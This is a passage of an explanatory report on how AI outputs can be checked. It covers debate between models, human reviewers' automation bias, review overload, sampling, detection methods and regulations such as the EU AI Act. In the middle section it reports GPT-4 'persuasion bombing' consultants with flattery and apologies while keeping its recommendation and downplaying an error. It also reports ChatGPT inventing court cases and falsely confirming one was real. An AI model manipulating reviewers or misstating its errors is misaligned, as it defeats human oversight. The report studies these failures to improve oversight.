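Someone still has to decide whether the objections are right, and a persuasive critic can talk people out of a correct answer. Debate is meant to prevent this by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but had little or no effect when the judge could see everything.

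Two later experiments compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19, half of whom held sceptical views about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Guessing would be right half the time in both experiments.

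| Claims and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Covid-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but advice from a single adviser did not. The gain was larger in the second experiment, though people were still right only 57.6 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance.

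Rahman and colleagues' figures also show how risky a lone critic can be. When the adviser correctly argued against a mistaken judge, the judge switched to the right answer in 75 per cent of 83 sessions, but when the adviser wrongly argued against a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the right answer in 51 per cent of 140 sessions. Suppose an official is inclined to accept 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound, and a lone critic attacks them all. At these rates, the official would reject 15 of the 20 unsound recommendations and 41 of the 80 sound ones, so mistakes would rise from 20 to 46. Attacking every recommendation would reduce mistakes only if more than 40 per cent of them were unsound. An official who knows that the critic has to object would probably be harder to persuade, but the calculation is still a good reason to hear an answer to each objection before deciding.

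Hearing both sides doesn't always help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language, and told them that the AI model they could consult was usually right. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting the model's first answer every time would have scored 75 per cent. The arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, which matter most to a reviewer. But people who read them gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, debate made people's confidence more accurate. Recchia and colleagues used models that are now very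 old, and better arguments might have produced a different result.

Replacing the human judge with a model makes debate less dependable. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

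Combining several human judges' independent verdicts worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote within groups of people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. An agency with three reviewers should therefore collect their verdicts separately before they meet.

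### Evidence from real decisions

These experiments with AI critics and debaters used bugs, puzzles and factual claims because the researchers needed a known answer to score each verdict. None of them studied an official, a doctor or a commander making a real decision. The results are better evidence about challenging the briefing's account of the inspection report than about challenging the briefing's forecast for next year.

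The agency could collect its own evidence by choosing half of its briefings at random for adversarial review, recording the probability of each forecast before and after the review, and counting how many objections the official upheld. A year later, it could compare both sets of probabilities with what happened. The comparison would work only for suppliers the agency kept, so the agency would learn more about the failures its reviewers missed than about the firms it suspended needlessly.

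## Can the person who decides be the last check?

After all the other checks, the supplier briefing reaches the official who has to act on it. The official has a deadline, other cases and hospitals waiting for gloves, unlike a reviewer whose only job is to look for faults in the briefing.

### Too much deference, or too little

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's advice. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, for example by suspending the supplier over an audit that never took place. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. Before the Minab strike, for instance, some staff reportedly expected the Maven software to flag outdated intelligence.

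People can also reject good advice, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion. An agency can therefore measure a human reviewer like any other check, by counting how often the reviewer rejects wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people rejected correct and incorrect advice. In their first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. (In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong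 answer to others, each with a short explanation.

People who worked alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for the people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

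Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. But the experiment recorded people's answers, not their thoughts, so it can't fully distinguish surrender from a reasonable decision to trust the chatbot. The participants didn't know that the researchers had rigged it, and they may have had good reason to expect correct answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account from Shaw and Nave's business school, accepts that deferring can be rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. In this experiment, people did slightly better overall with the chatbot than without it, solving about 51 per cent of the puzzles if half of its answers were wrong.

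But they did poorly as a check on the chatbot. The table also includes the second experiment, in which 485 people had access to the chatbot and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle.

| Experiment | Wrong advice rejected (detection rate) | Right advice rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| First, no time limit | 20% | 7% |
| Second, no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% |

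With 30 seconds per puzzle, people rejected right advice slightly more often than wrong advice, so their review was no better than chance. Some may have run out of time, and the time limit had no statistically significant effect on their ability to tell good advice from bad.

A third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Half of them received a 20-cent bonus for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent, which means they still accepted more than half of it.

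People who trusted AI more were considerably more likely to follow wrong advice, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In a Lancaster University experiment described in ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, people with positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but only when the guidance they received came from an AI system rather than a person. An agency's most enthusiastic AI user may therefore be a poor choice to review AI outputs.

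These puzzles were a hard test because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people's intuition suggested. The people who consulted it were probably the least sure of their own answers. An experienced purchasing official with the inspection report at hand might do much better.

### Asking the model to defend itself

An official who doubts a claim in the briefing may ask the model to justify it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* describes what happened when consultants did this with GPT-4. In the underlying study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and others followed Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants as they analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical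 Tricks* (2026) reports 244 consultants, which may be the larger group from which the 72 came.

The researchers logged every exchange and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, the model typically gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of logical arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. In some replies, the model apologised for an error but presented it as minor. The researchers call this behaviour "persuasion bombing".

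The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how often it misled anyone. Defending a recommendation is also the right response when the recommendation is sound. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may respond differently. Still, a model's defence of its own answer isn't independent evidence for that answer, however polite or thorough. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and using separate models as critics. If the official asks the model whether the supplier's quality control really collapsed, it may return several paragraphs about inspection standards. Opening the inspection report would take a few minutes and show that inspectors rejected two of forty batches.

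### More output than people can review

Checking outside the chat takes time, and AI systems can produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 that AI should double its developers' output. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The study covered 196,212 pull requests written by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

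The company reached its target after ten months. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
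|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number without any human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to about 65. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and approved twice as many without comment as before.

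Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The result is encouraging, and may mean that the automated reviewers were catching faults. But it doesn't prove that review was adequate, because faults that weaker review let through would raise the share only if somebody noticed them and reversed the changes.

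Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The figures also don't measure whether the code has become harder to maintain, which may not become apparent for years. A more direct test would be to choose a few hundred silently approved changes at random, have experienced developers review them thoroughly, and count the faults they find.

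Open-source projects show a milder version of the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

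Outside software, most of the evidence comes from surveys. In a GWI survey of UK business leaders, 29 per cent said they verify AI outputs most of the time, and 31 per cent said they do so occasionally. According to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 36 per cent cross-check with a different AI tool, which can miss errors that both tools share. Fifty-six per cent had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

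The founder of GWI, a market research company, recommends basing decisions on "fresh, representative evidence from real people at scale", which is roughly what GWI sells. In a survey of 2,000 UK workers for O'Reilly, a company that sells training, 24 per cent said they verify AI answers before acting on them. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* quotes an O'Reilly executive who recommends more training. These commercial interests don't make the figures false, but people may misreport their own habits. People who never check AI outputs will also discover fewer errors, so the 56 per cent could be too low.

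### When the model is right and the reviewer is wrong

Making reviewers more careful does not always help, because a reviewer who knows less than the model can replace right answers with wrong ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and solutions. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems.

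At first, the team thought that Astra had made several more errors. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected them, Astra's answer was right every time. If the team had treated the experts' solutions as final, they would have marked correct work as wrong. (A mistake that Astra shared with an expert would not have produced a disagreement, so nobody would have had the same reason to look for it.)

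Some evidence suggests that overrides can lower accuracy in other kinds of work too, but it is fairly thin and comes from old models. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reported on an experiment with more than 750 BCG consultants. On tasks that suited the model, people's efforts to improve its output could make it worse. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted a model did slightly worse than if they had accepted its first answer every time.

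A reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who rejects answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment would reject about 10 of the wrong answers (20.2 per cent) and about 69 of the right ones (7.3 per cent). If the reviewer reverses every rejected answer, errors rise from 50 to about 109. At these rates, reversing answers reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than about 27 per cent of the time.

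If the reviewer instead sends the 79 rejected answers for a closer check, the agency can correct 10 errors without creating new ones, provided the closer check is reliable. The official should therefore investigate a disagreement with an accurate model, as the physicists did, before overruling the model.

Even if the model forecasts late deliveries very accurately, the official still has to weigh the risk of a glove shortage against the harm to the supplier. The official can also misread an accurate forecast. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recalls King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. The prediction was right, but Croesus misunderstood it and destroyed his own empire by attacking. Probasco and colleagues therefore want commanders to ask how operators understand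 an AI system's outputs, and to assess the person and the machine as a single system.

### Judging first and seeing the evidence

Shaw advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer before consulting an AI system. The official could read the delivery record, write down a probability that the supplier will fail next year's contract, and only then open the briefing. If the official writes 5 per cent and the briefing predicts failure, the official can see from the difference where to look. An official who reads the briefing first can no longer give an independent estimate.

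The experimental support for this exact procedure is indirect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Cognitive forcing reduced their reliance on wrong predictions. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) similarly proposes prompts, checklists and delays for high-stakes decisions. But a delay doesn't guarantee that people will think, and someone who has committed to a wrong estimate may become more likely to reject good advice. Judging first also takes longer, so the agency would probably have to reserve it for its most serious decisions.

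Software can also show the official the evidence instead of a verdict. If it labels a claim "supported", the official can accept the label without reading anything. If it instead displays the claim "quality control had collapsed" beside the inspectors' finding that two of forty batches failed, the official has to compare them. The software should copy the evidence directly from the source and keep it short. In the BCG study, GPT-4's replies also contained a lot of data, but the model had selected it to support its own recommendation.

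### Planted errors

To test whether its officials really check their briefings, an agency can plant errors in some of them, much as OpenAI planted bugs to test CriticGPT. In the purchasing agency, a colleague could change a rejection rate or add an invented audit, then tell the official as soon as they have approved or rejected the briefing, before anyone acts on it.

Suppose an official catches 15 of 20 planted errors. The detection rate is then 75 per cent, but with so few errors the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 per cent. The agency should also count how often the official rejects correct claims, because an official who rejects everything would catch all 20.

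Planted errors may improve the review as well as measure it, because the agency knows the right answers and can give officials immediate feedback. Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined such feedback with a bonus, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback alone. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because an official who becomes good at spotting invented audits may still miss an overstated inspection report.

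### Checking a sample

An organisation can check only some of an AI system's output when there is too much for anyone to review. Utah began a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

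Each stage protects patients differently. Approval in advance can keep a bad prescription from reaching the patient. A later review can still correct the treatment, but the patient may already have used the medication. Reviewing a weekly sample doesn't directly protect most patients, and mainly helps the operator check whether the system as a whole is still working.

The number of prescriptions reviewed also limits what the early reviews can establish. If a physician who never misses an error finds none in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 prescriptions without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. But if the physician notices only one error in five, roughly the detection rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the limits rise to about 15 and 3 per cent.

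A weekly sample may also be slow to reveal a problem. If the physician checks 20 random prescriptions a week and recognises every error among them, the chance of finding at least one in a given week is 18 per cent when the error rate is 1 per cent, and 64 per cent when it is 5 per cent. A sensible operator would return to checking every prescription after a major change to the model, because the earlier results describe the old version.

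Sampling works better for acne creams than for supplier suspensions, which are rarer and can do more damage. The purchasing agency could check only a random sample of its routine delivery summaries and use the time saved to have an official open the cited sources whenever a model recommends suspension.

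## What do laws and standards require to be checked?

The main laws and standards are fairly specific about what goes into an AI system. For outputs, most require only that somebody is able to check them, and let the organisation choose the method and the acceptable error rate.

### Two controls in an American catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards that federal agencies must use and many companies follow voluntarily. The catalogue treats inputs and outputs separately. Control SI-10, "information input validation", requires an organisation to check the validity of whichever inputs it chooses to list. In NIST's example, a field accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so 387, "abc" and "%K%" are invalid. Optional additions to SI-10 restrict inputs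 to trusted sources, keep data separate from commands, and let only authorised people override the check.

NIST adds that input validation "ensures accurate and correct inputs". That claim is too strong, because the outdated certificate entry in the supplier case would pass input validation.

The output control, SI-15 ("information output filtering"), requires organisations to validate that the output of programs they select is "consistent with the expected content", as quoted in the Aerospace Corporation's *SI-15*. The accompanying discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-15 Mappings*, gives the example of an SQL injection, which can make a program return data it should never show. The filter should detect such content, block it and alert whoever monitors the system.

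"Expected" therefore describes the kind of content, whether or not it is true. The invented government audit has a title, a date and a reference number, which are what software would check for in an audit.

NIST also groups its controls into baselines, starting sets for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. STIGViewer, a website that catalogues security controls, lists SI-10 in the moderate and high baselines. *SI-15*, a guide from the security vendor UpGuard, lists no baseline for the output control, so an agency can apparently adopt a whole baseline without filtering outputs.

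### An unfinished adaptation to AI

NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI by writing "overlays", which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls and guidance tailored from a baseline. The project covers generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the project took that name in October because an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but it still covers the same systems.

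The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) issued in January. It covers software that forecasts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. The outline works through 11 controls, but it only lists SI-10 and SI-15 among further controls proposed for inclusion and does not explain what a valid input or expected output would be for a model. NIST planned to publish a full draft by the end of June 2026, but its project page still listed none on 20 October. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027.

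Two of the 11 controls concern validation. Under one, models are not expected to go into use until they meet quality metrics that each organisation defines for itself. The other recommends searching incoming data for system commands, as software does for SQL injections. This may work for sensor readings, but for a language model that reads a supplier's letter, it relies on the comparison with SQL injection that the NCSC's David C warned against. The overlay for generative AI will therefore need a different approach. The overlays will be optional even when finished, since NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

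### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are either parts of products already covered by safety rules or stand-alone systems for uses the Act lists in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. The list does not include public purchasing, so a recommendation to suspend a glove supplier would probably not be covered. The Act also exempts military systems, such as software for selecting targets.

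The quotations below come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Article 10 covers the data developers use to train, validate and test a system. They must document where the data came from, examine it for bias and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The outdated certificate entry would not be in any of these data sets, because the agency's search tool retrieves it long after development. Article 26 does cover such records, but it requires only that the organisation using a system ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. An outdated record can meet both conditions.

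Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider (usually the developer) must declare in the instructions for use. Article 9 adds that the provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The Act lets the provider choose the error rate. Article 15 also requires systems to withstand attempts to poison their training data or trick them with manipulated inputs. If a system continues to learn after release, the same article requires its developers to limit the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs.

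Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements do not oblige anyone to examine a particular output.

The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the system's log must record who they were. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate, so the check may be missing in some of the cases where a false match could do the most harm.

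A second reviewer helps, but perhaps not much. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people spotted 20 per cent of wrong answers. If each reviewer spotted false matches at that rate and their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would stop 36 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because two people looking at the same pair of similar faces are likely to make the same mistake.

### When the European rules apply

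The requirements in Articles 10, 14 and 15 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
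| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An employer could therefore buy a screening system in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without the provider having to declare its accuracy.

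The amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 15 unchanged and made one small change to Article 10, moving its rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new article. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays in technical standards as one reason for the changes. These standards are supposed to specify how providers can meet the general requirements. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes the standard on accuracy and robustness as still in development.

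### Medicine, courts and intelligence

In American medicine, whether a product allows human review helps determine whether the government regulates it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). If software fails any of them, the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes.

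Two of the criteria concern inputs. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that analyses medical images or a continuous signal, such as a heart trace, remains a device, but software that works from laboratory results, patient records or clinical guidelines can qualify for the exemption. The FDA expects general medical information, such as guidelines and published studies, to be independently verified as accurate and "not omitting material information". This check is stricter than a format test and covers omissions, which most output checks miss.

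The other two criteria concern outputs. The software must offer recommendations rather than direct the clinician. It must also be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so the clinician does not rely primarily on it. Frier Levitt, a law firm, reports that the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that outputs should include context about the individual patient.

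The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has. For example, it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

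This is a sensible test of what a clinician could review, but it does not show that anyone did. The exemption also lets the software reach hospitals without the FDA assessing it first, so the clinician's review may be the only independent check. A recommendation that cites an invented study would look reviewable to a clinician who did not try to find the study.

Courts make whoever signs a document responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments and factual claims have support, based on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule predates language models and applies however the lawyer produced the text. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked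 ChatGPT whether a case was real and received false confirmation. Some courts, including Connecticut's, have added rules specifically about AI.

Courts impose sanctions only after receiving a bad filing, but lawyers also face an opponent with a strong motive to look up every citation. The purchasing agency has no such opponent unless it shows the supplier the briefing before deciding.

US intelligence standards deal more directly with the content of an output. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. It also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent. Directive 206, from the same year, requires analysts to cite their sources and describe anything that affects the sources' credibility.

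Under these rules, the supplier briefing would have to present the three late deliveries as evidence and, separately, the prediction of failure as a judgement with a probability. Following the rules would not reveal that the audit was invented unless somebody looked it up.

### What each text requires

No text in the table sets a numerical error rate of its own.

| Text | Check on outputs | Method | Error rate | Who is responsible |
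|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SI-10 | None, covers inputs | Format, range and source tests | None | The organisation |
| NIST SI-15 | Required for programs the organisation selects | Left open | None | The organisation |
| AI Act, Article 10 | None, covers development data | Lists practices, such as examining data for bias | None | The provider |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be possible | Left open | None | The provider, for the design |
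| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Required before anyone acts | Two people verify separately | None | The organisation using the system |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Testing of the system before sale | Left open | The provider sets it | The provider |
| FDA's review criterion | Must be possible | Recommends what to show the clinician | None | The software's maker, for making review possible |
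| Rule 11 | Required before filing | "Reasonable" inquiry | None | Whoever signs |
| Directives 203 and 206 | Products must meet the standards | Citations and fixed probability terms | None | Analysts and their agencies |

### Oversight on paper

Critics of human oversight rules worry that organisations can comply without catching any errors. For example, an employer could buy a screening system with an override button, show its staff a slide about automation bias, and appoint a trained overseer who approves every recommendation within seconds. Article 14 calls for "effective" oversight but doesn't define "effective" by any result, such as the share of wrong recommendations the overseer rejects. A regulator might still object that the employer's oversight isn't effective, but no regulator can enforce the article before December 2027.

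The Act's wording on automation bias is particularly weak. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but people can be aware of a bias without avoiding it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people accepted most of the wrong advice even with a bonus and feedback. The Omnibus also made the general duty to train staff easier to satisfy, since organisations no longer have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of AI literacy. Lewis Silkin notes that stricter rules on competence and training still apply to organisations that use high-risk systems.

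A deeper criticism is that people cannot properly oversee a machine more capable than they are. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, reports this argument but defends the requirement as a way to respect human autonomy. That is a good reason to leave some decisions to people, but it doesn't show that they will notice errors. A better reply is that checking an output is often much easier than producing it, though this helps only if the overseer has a definite task, such as opening the inspection report. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, recommends that organisations specify what a human reviewer should verify.

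Lawmakers can reasonably defend leaving the method open on the grounds that any method they prescribed would soon be out of date. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, repeated sampling of the same model was a prominent way to detect hallucinations. Two years later, Bera and colleagues found that two versions of it did hardly better than guessing on the questions they tested. An organisation legally required to use such a method might have kept paying for it and had less money for better checks. Even technical standards, which are easier to revise than laws, have arrived too late for the Act's original timetable.

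This defence is weaker for methods that don't depend on the technology. Opening a cited source will remain useful whatever model wrote the citation, and so will having two people verify a match separately. The defence also doesn't justify the lack of any measured result. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are without telling them how to achieve it. A similar rule could require organisations to test their overseers with planted errors and report the detection and false alarm rates. Organisations could cheat by planting errors that are easy to spot, so a regulator would have to supply the errors or inspect a sample of them.

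## How do the output checks compare, and how should they be combined?

Laws and standards mostly don't specify the method or the error rate, so the purchasing agency has to choose both. The table compares the agency's five options.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | What it relies on | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Wrong sums, values or titles missing from a record, forbidden actions | Errors in the record, and anything without a written rule | The rule and the record | Almost nothing to run, but somebody has to write the rule | Strong where a rule exists |
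| Cross-model consistency | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that the models share | The models making different mistakes | One or more extra model runs | Many measurements, mostly on test questions |
| Source verification | Invented sources, claims that go beyond their source | Errors in the source, omissions | The source, and the judge model or reader | Very little for lookups, more for judging each claim | Strong for existence, fair for support |
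| Red-team review | Weak reasoning, hidden assumptions | False facts that nobody looks up | The critic's knowledge, and whoever rules on the objections | From one model run to hours of work | Mixed, with none from real decisions about AI outputs |
| Human review | Potentially any error | Plausible errors, and whatever a hurried reader skips | The reviewer's knowledge, time and independence | Minutes to hours of scarce time | Mostly puzzles and software, where people missed a lot |

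The next table applies each check to the four faults in the supplier briefing. The entries are judgements about how the checks work, not measurements.

| Fault | Deterministic check | Cross-model consistency | Source verification | Red-team review | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented audit | Yes, with the audit office's register | Probably | Yes | Perhaps | If the official looks for the audit |
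| Overstated inspection report | Only if "collapsed" has a threshold | Perhaps | Yes | Probably | If the official opens the report |
| Outdated certificate entry | Only with the live register | No, if the models share the agency's files | Only with the live register | Perhaps | If the official calls the certifier |
| Weak forecast | No | Perhaps | No | Probably | Perhaps |

No single check reliably catches all four. Lookups in two outside registers would catch the audit and the certificate, reading the cited passage would catch the overstatement, and someone needs to argue against the forecast. Cross-model consistency is mainly useful for showing where a check that takes more work is worth running, and it is not the best check for any of the four.

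### Studies that compare checks on the same outputs

*HalluScan* ran six detection methods on the same 600 answers, which four small open models had given to 150 questions from three public test sets.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model rates its own claims | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.64 |
| A small model tests whether the evidence implies each claim | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
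| A judge model | 0.51 |
| Comparison with retrieved documents | 0.45 |

This ranking is not reliable evidence against source verification. For the last three methods, higher scores tended to go with right answers instead of wrong ones, so the researcher reversed the scores after seeing the results. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so retrieval would have scored about 0.55 and ranked fourth without the reversal. Averaging over models and test sets, instead of pooling all the answers, also swaps the top two methods.

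A bigger problem with the pooled figures is that error rates differed widely between the test sets. The models were wrong on 93 per cent of the answers in one set, 74 per cent in another and 2.5 per cent in the third. A rule that ignored the content of the answers and ranked them only by test set, with the first set as most suspect and the third as least, would have had an AUROC of about 0.91, much higher than any of the six methods achieved.

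A second comparison, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), tested four detectors on trivia questions and found a different order. For one small model, a simple measure of word overlap between answers had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.69 for semantic entropy. But that model answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly, and the other model only five, so the confidence intervals are wide.

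*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative comparison and covers a wider range of checks. It used 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, every method received the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

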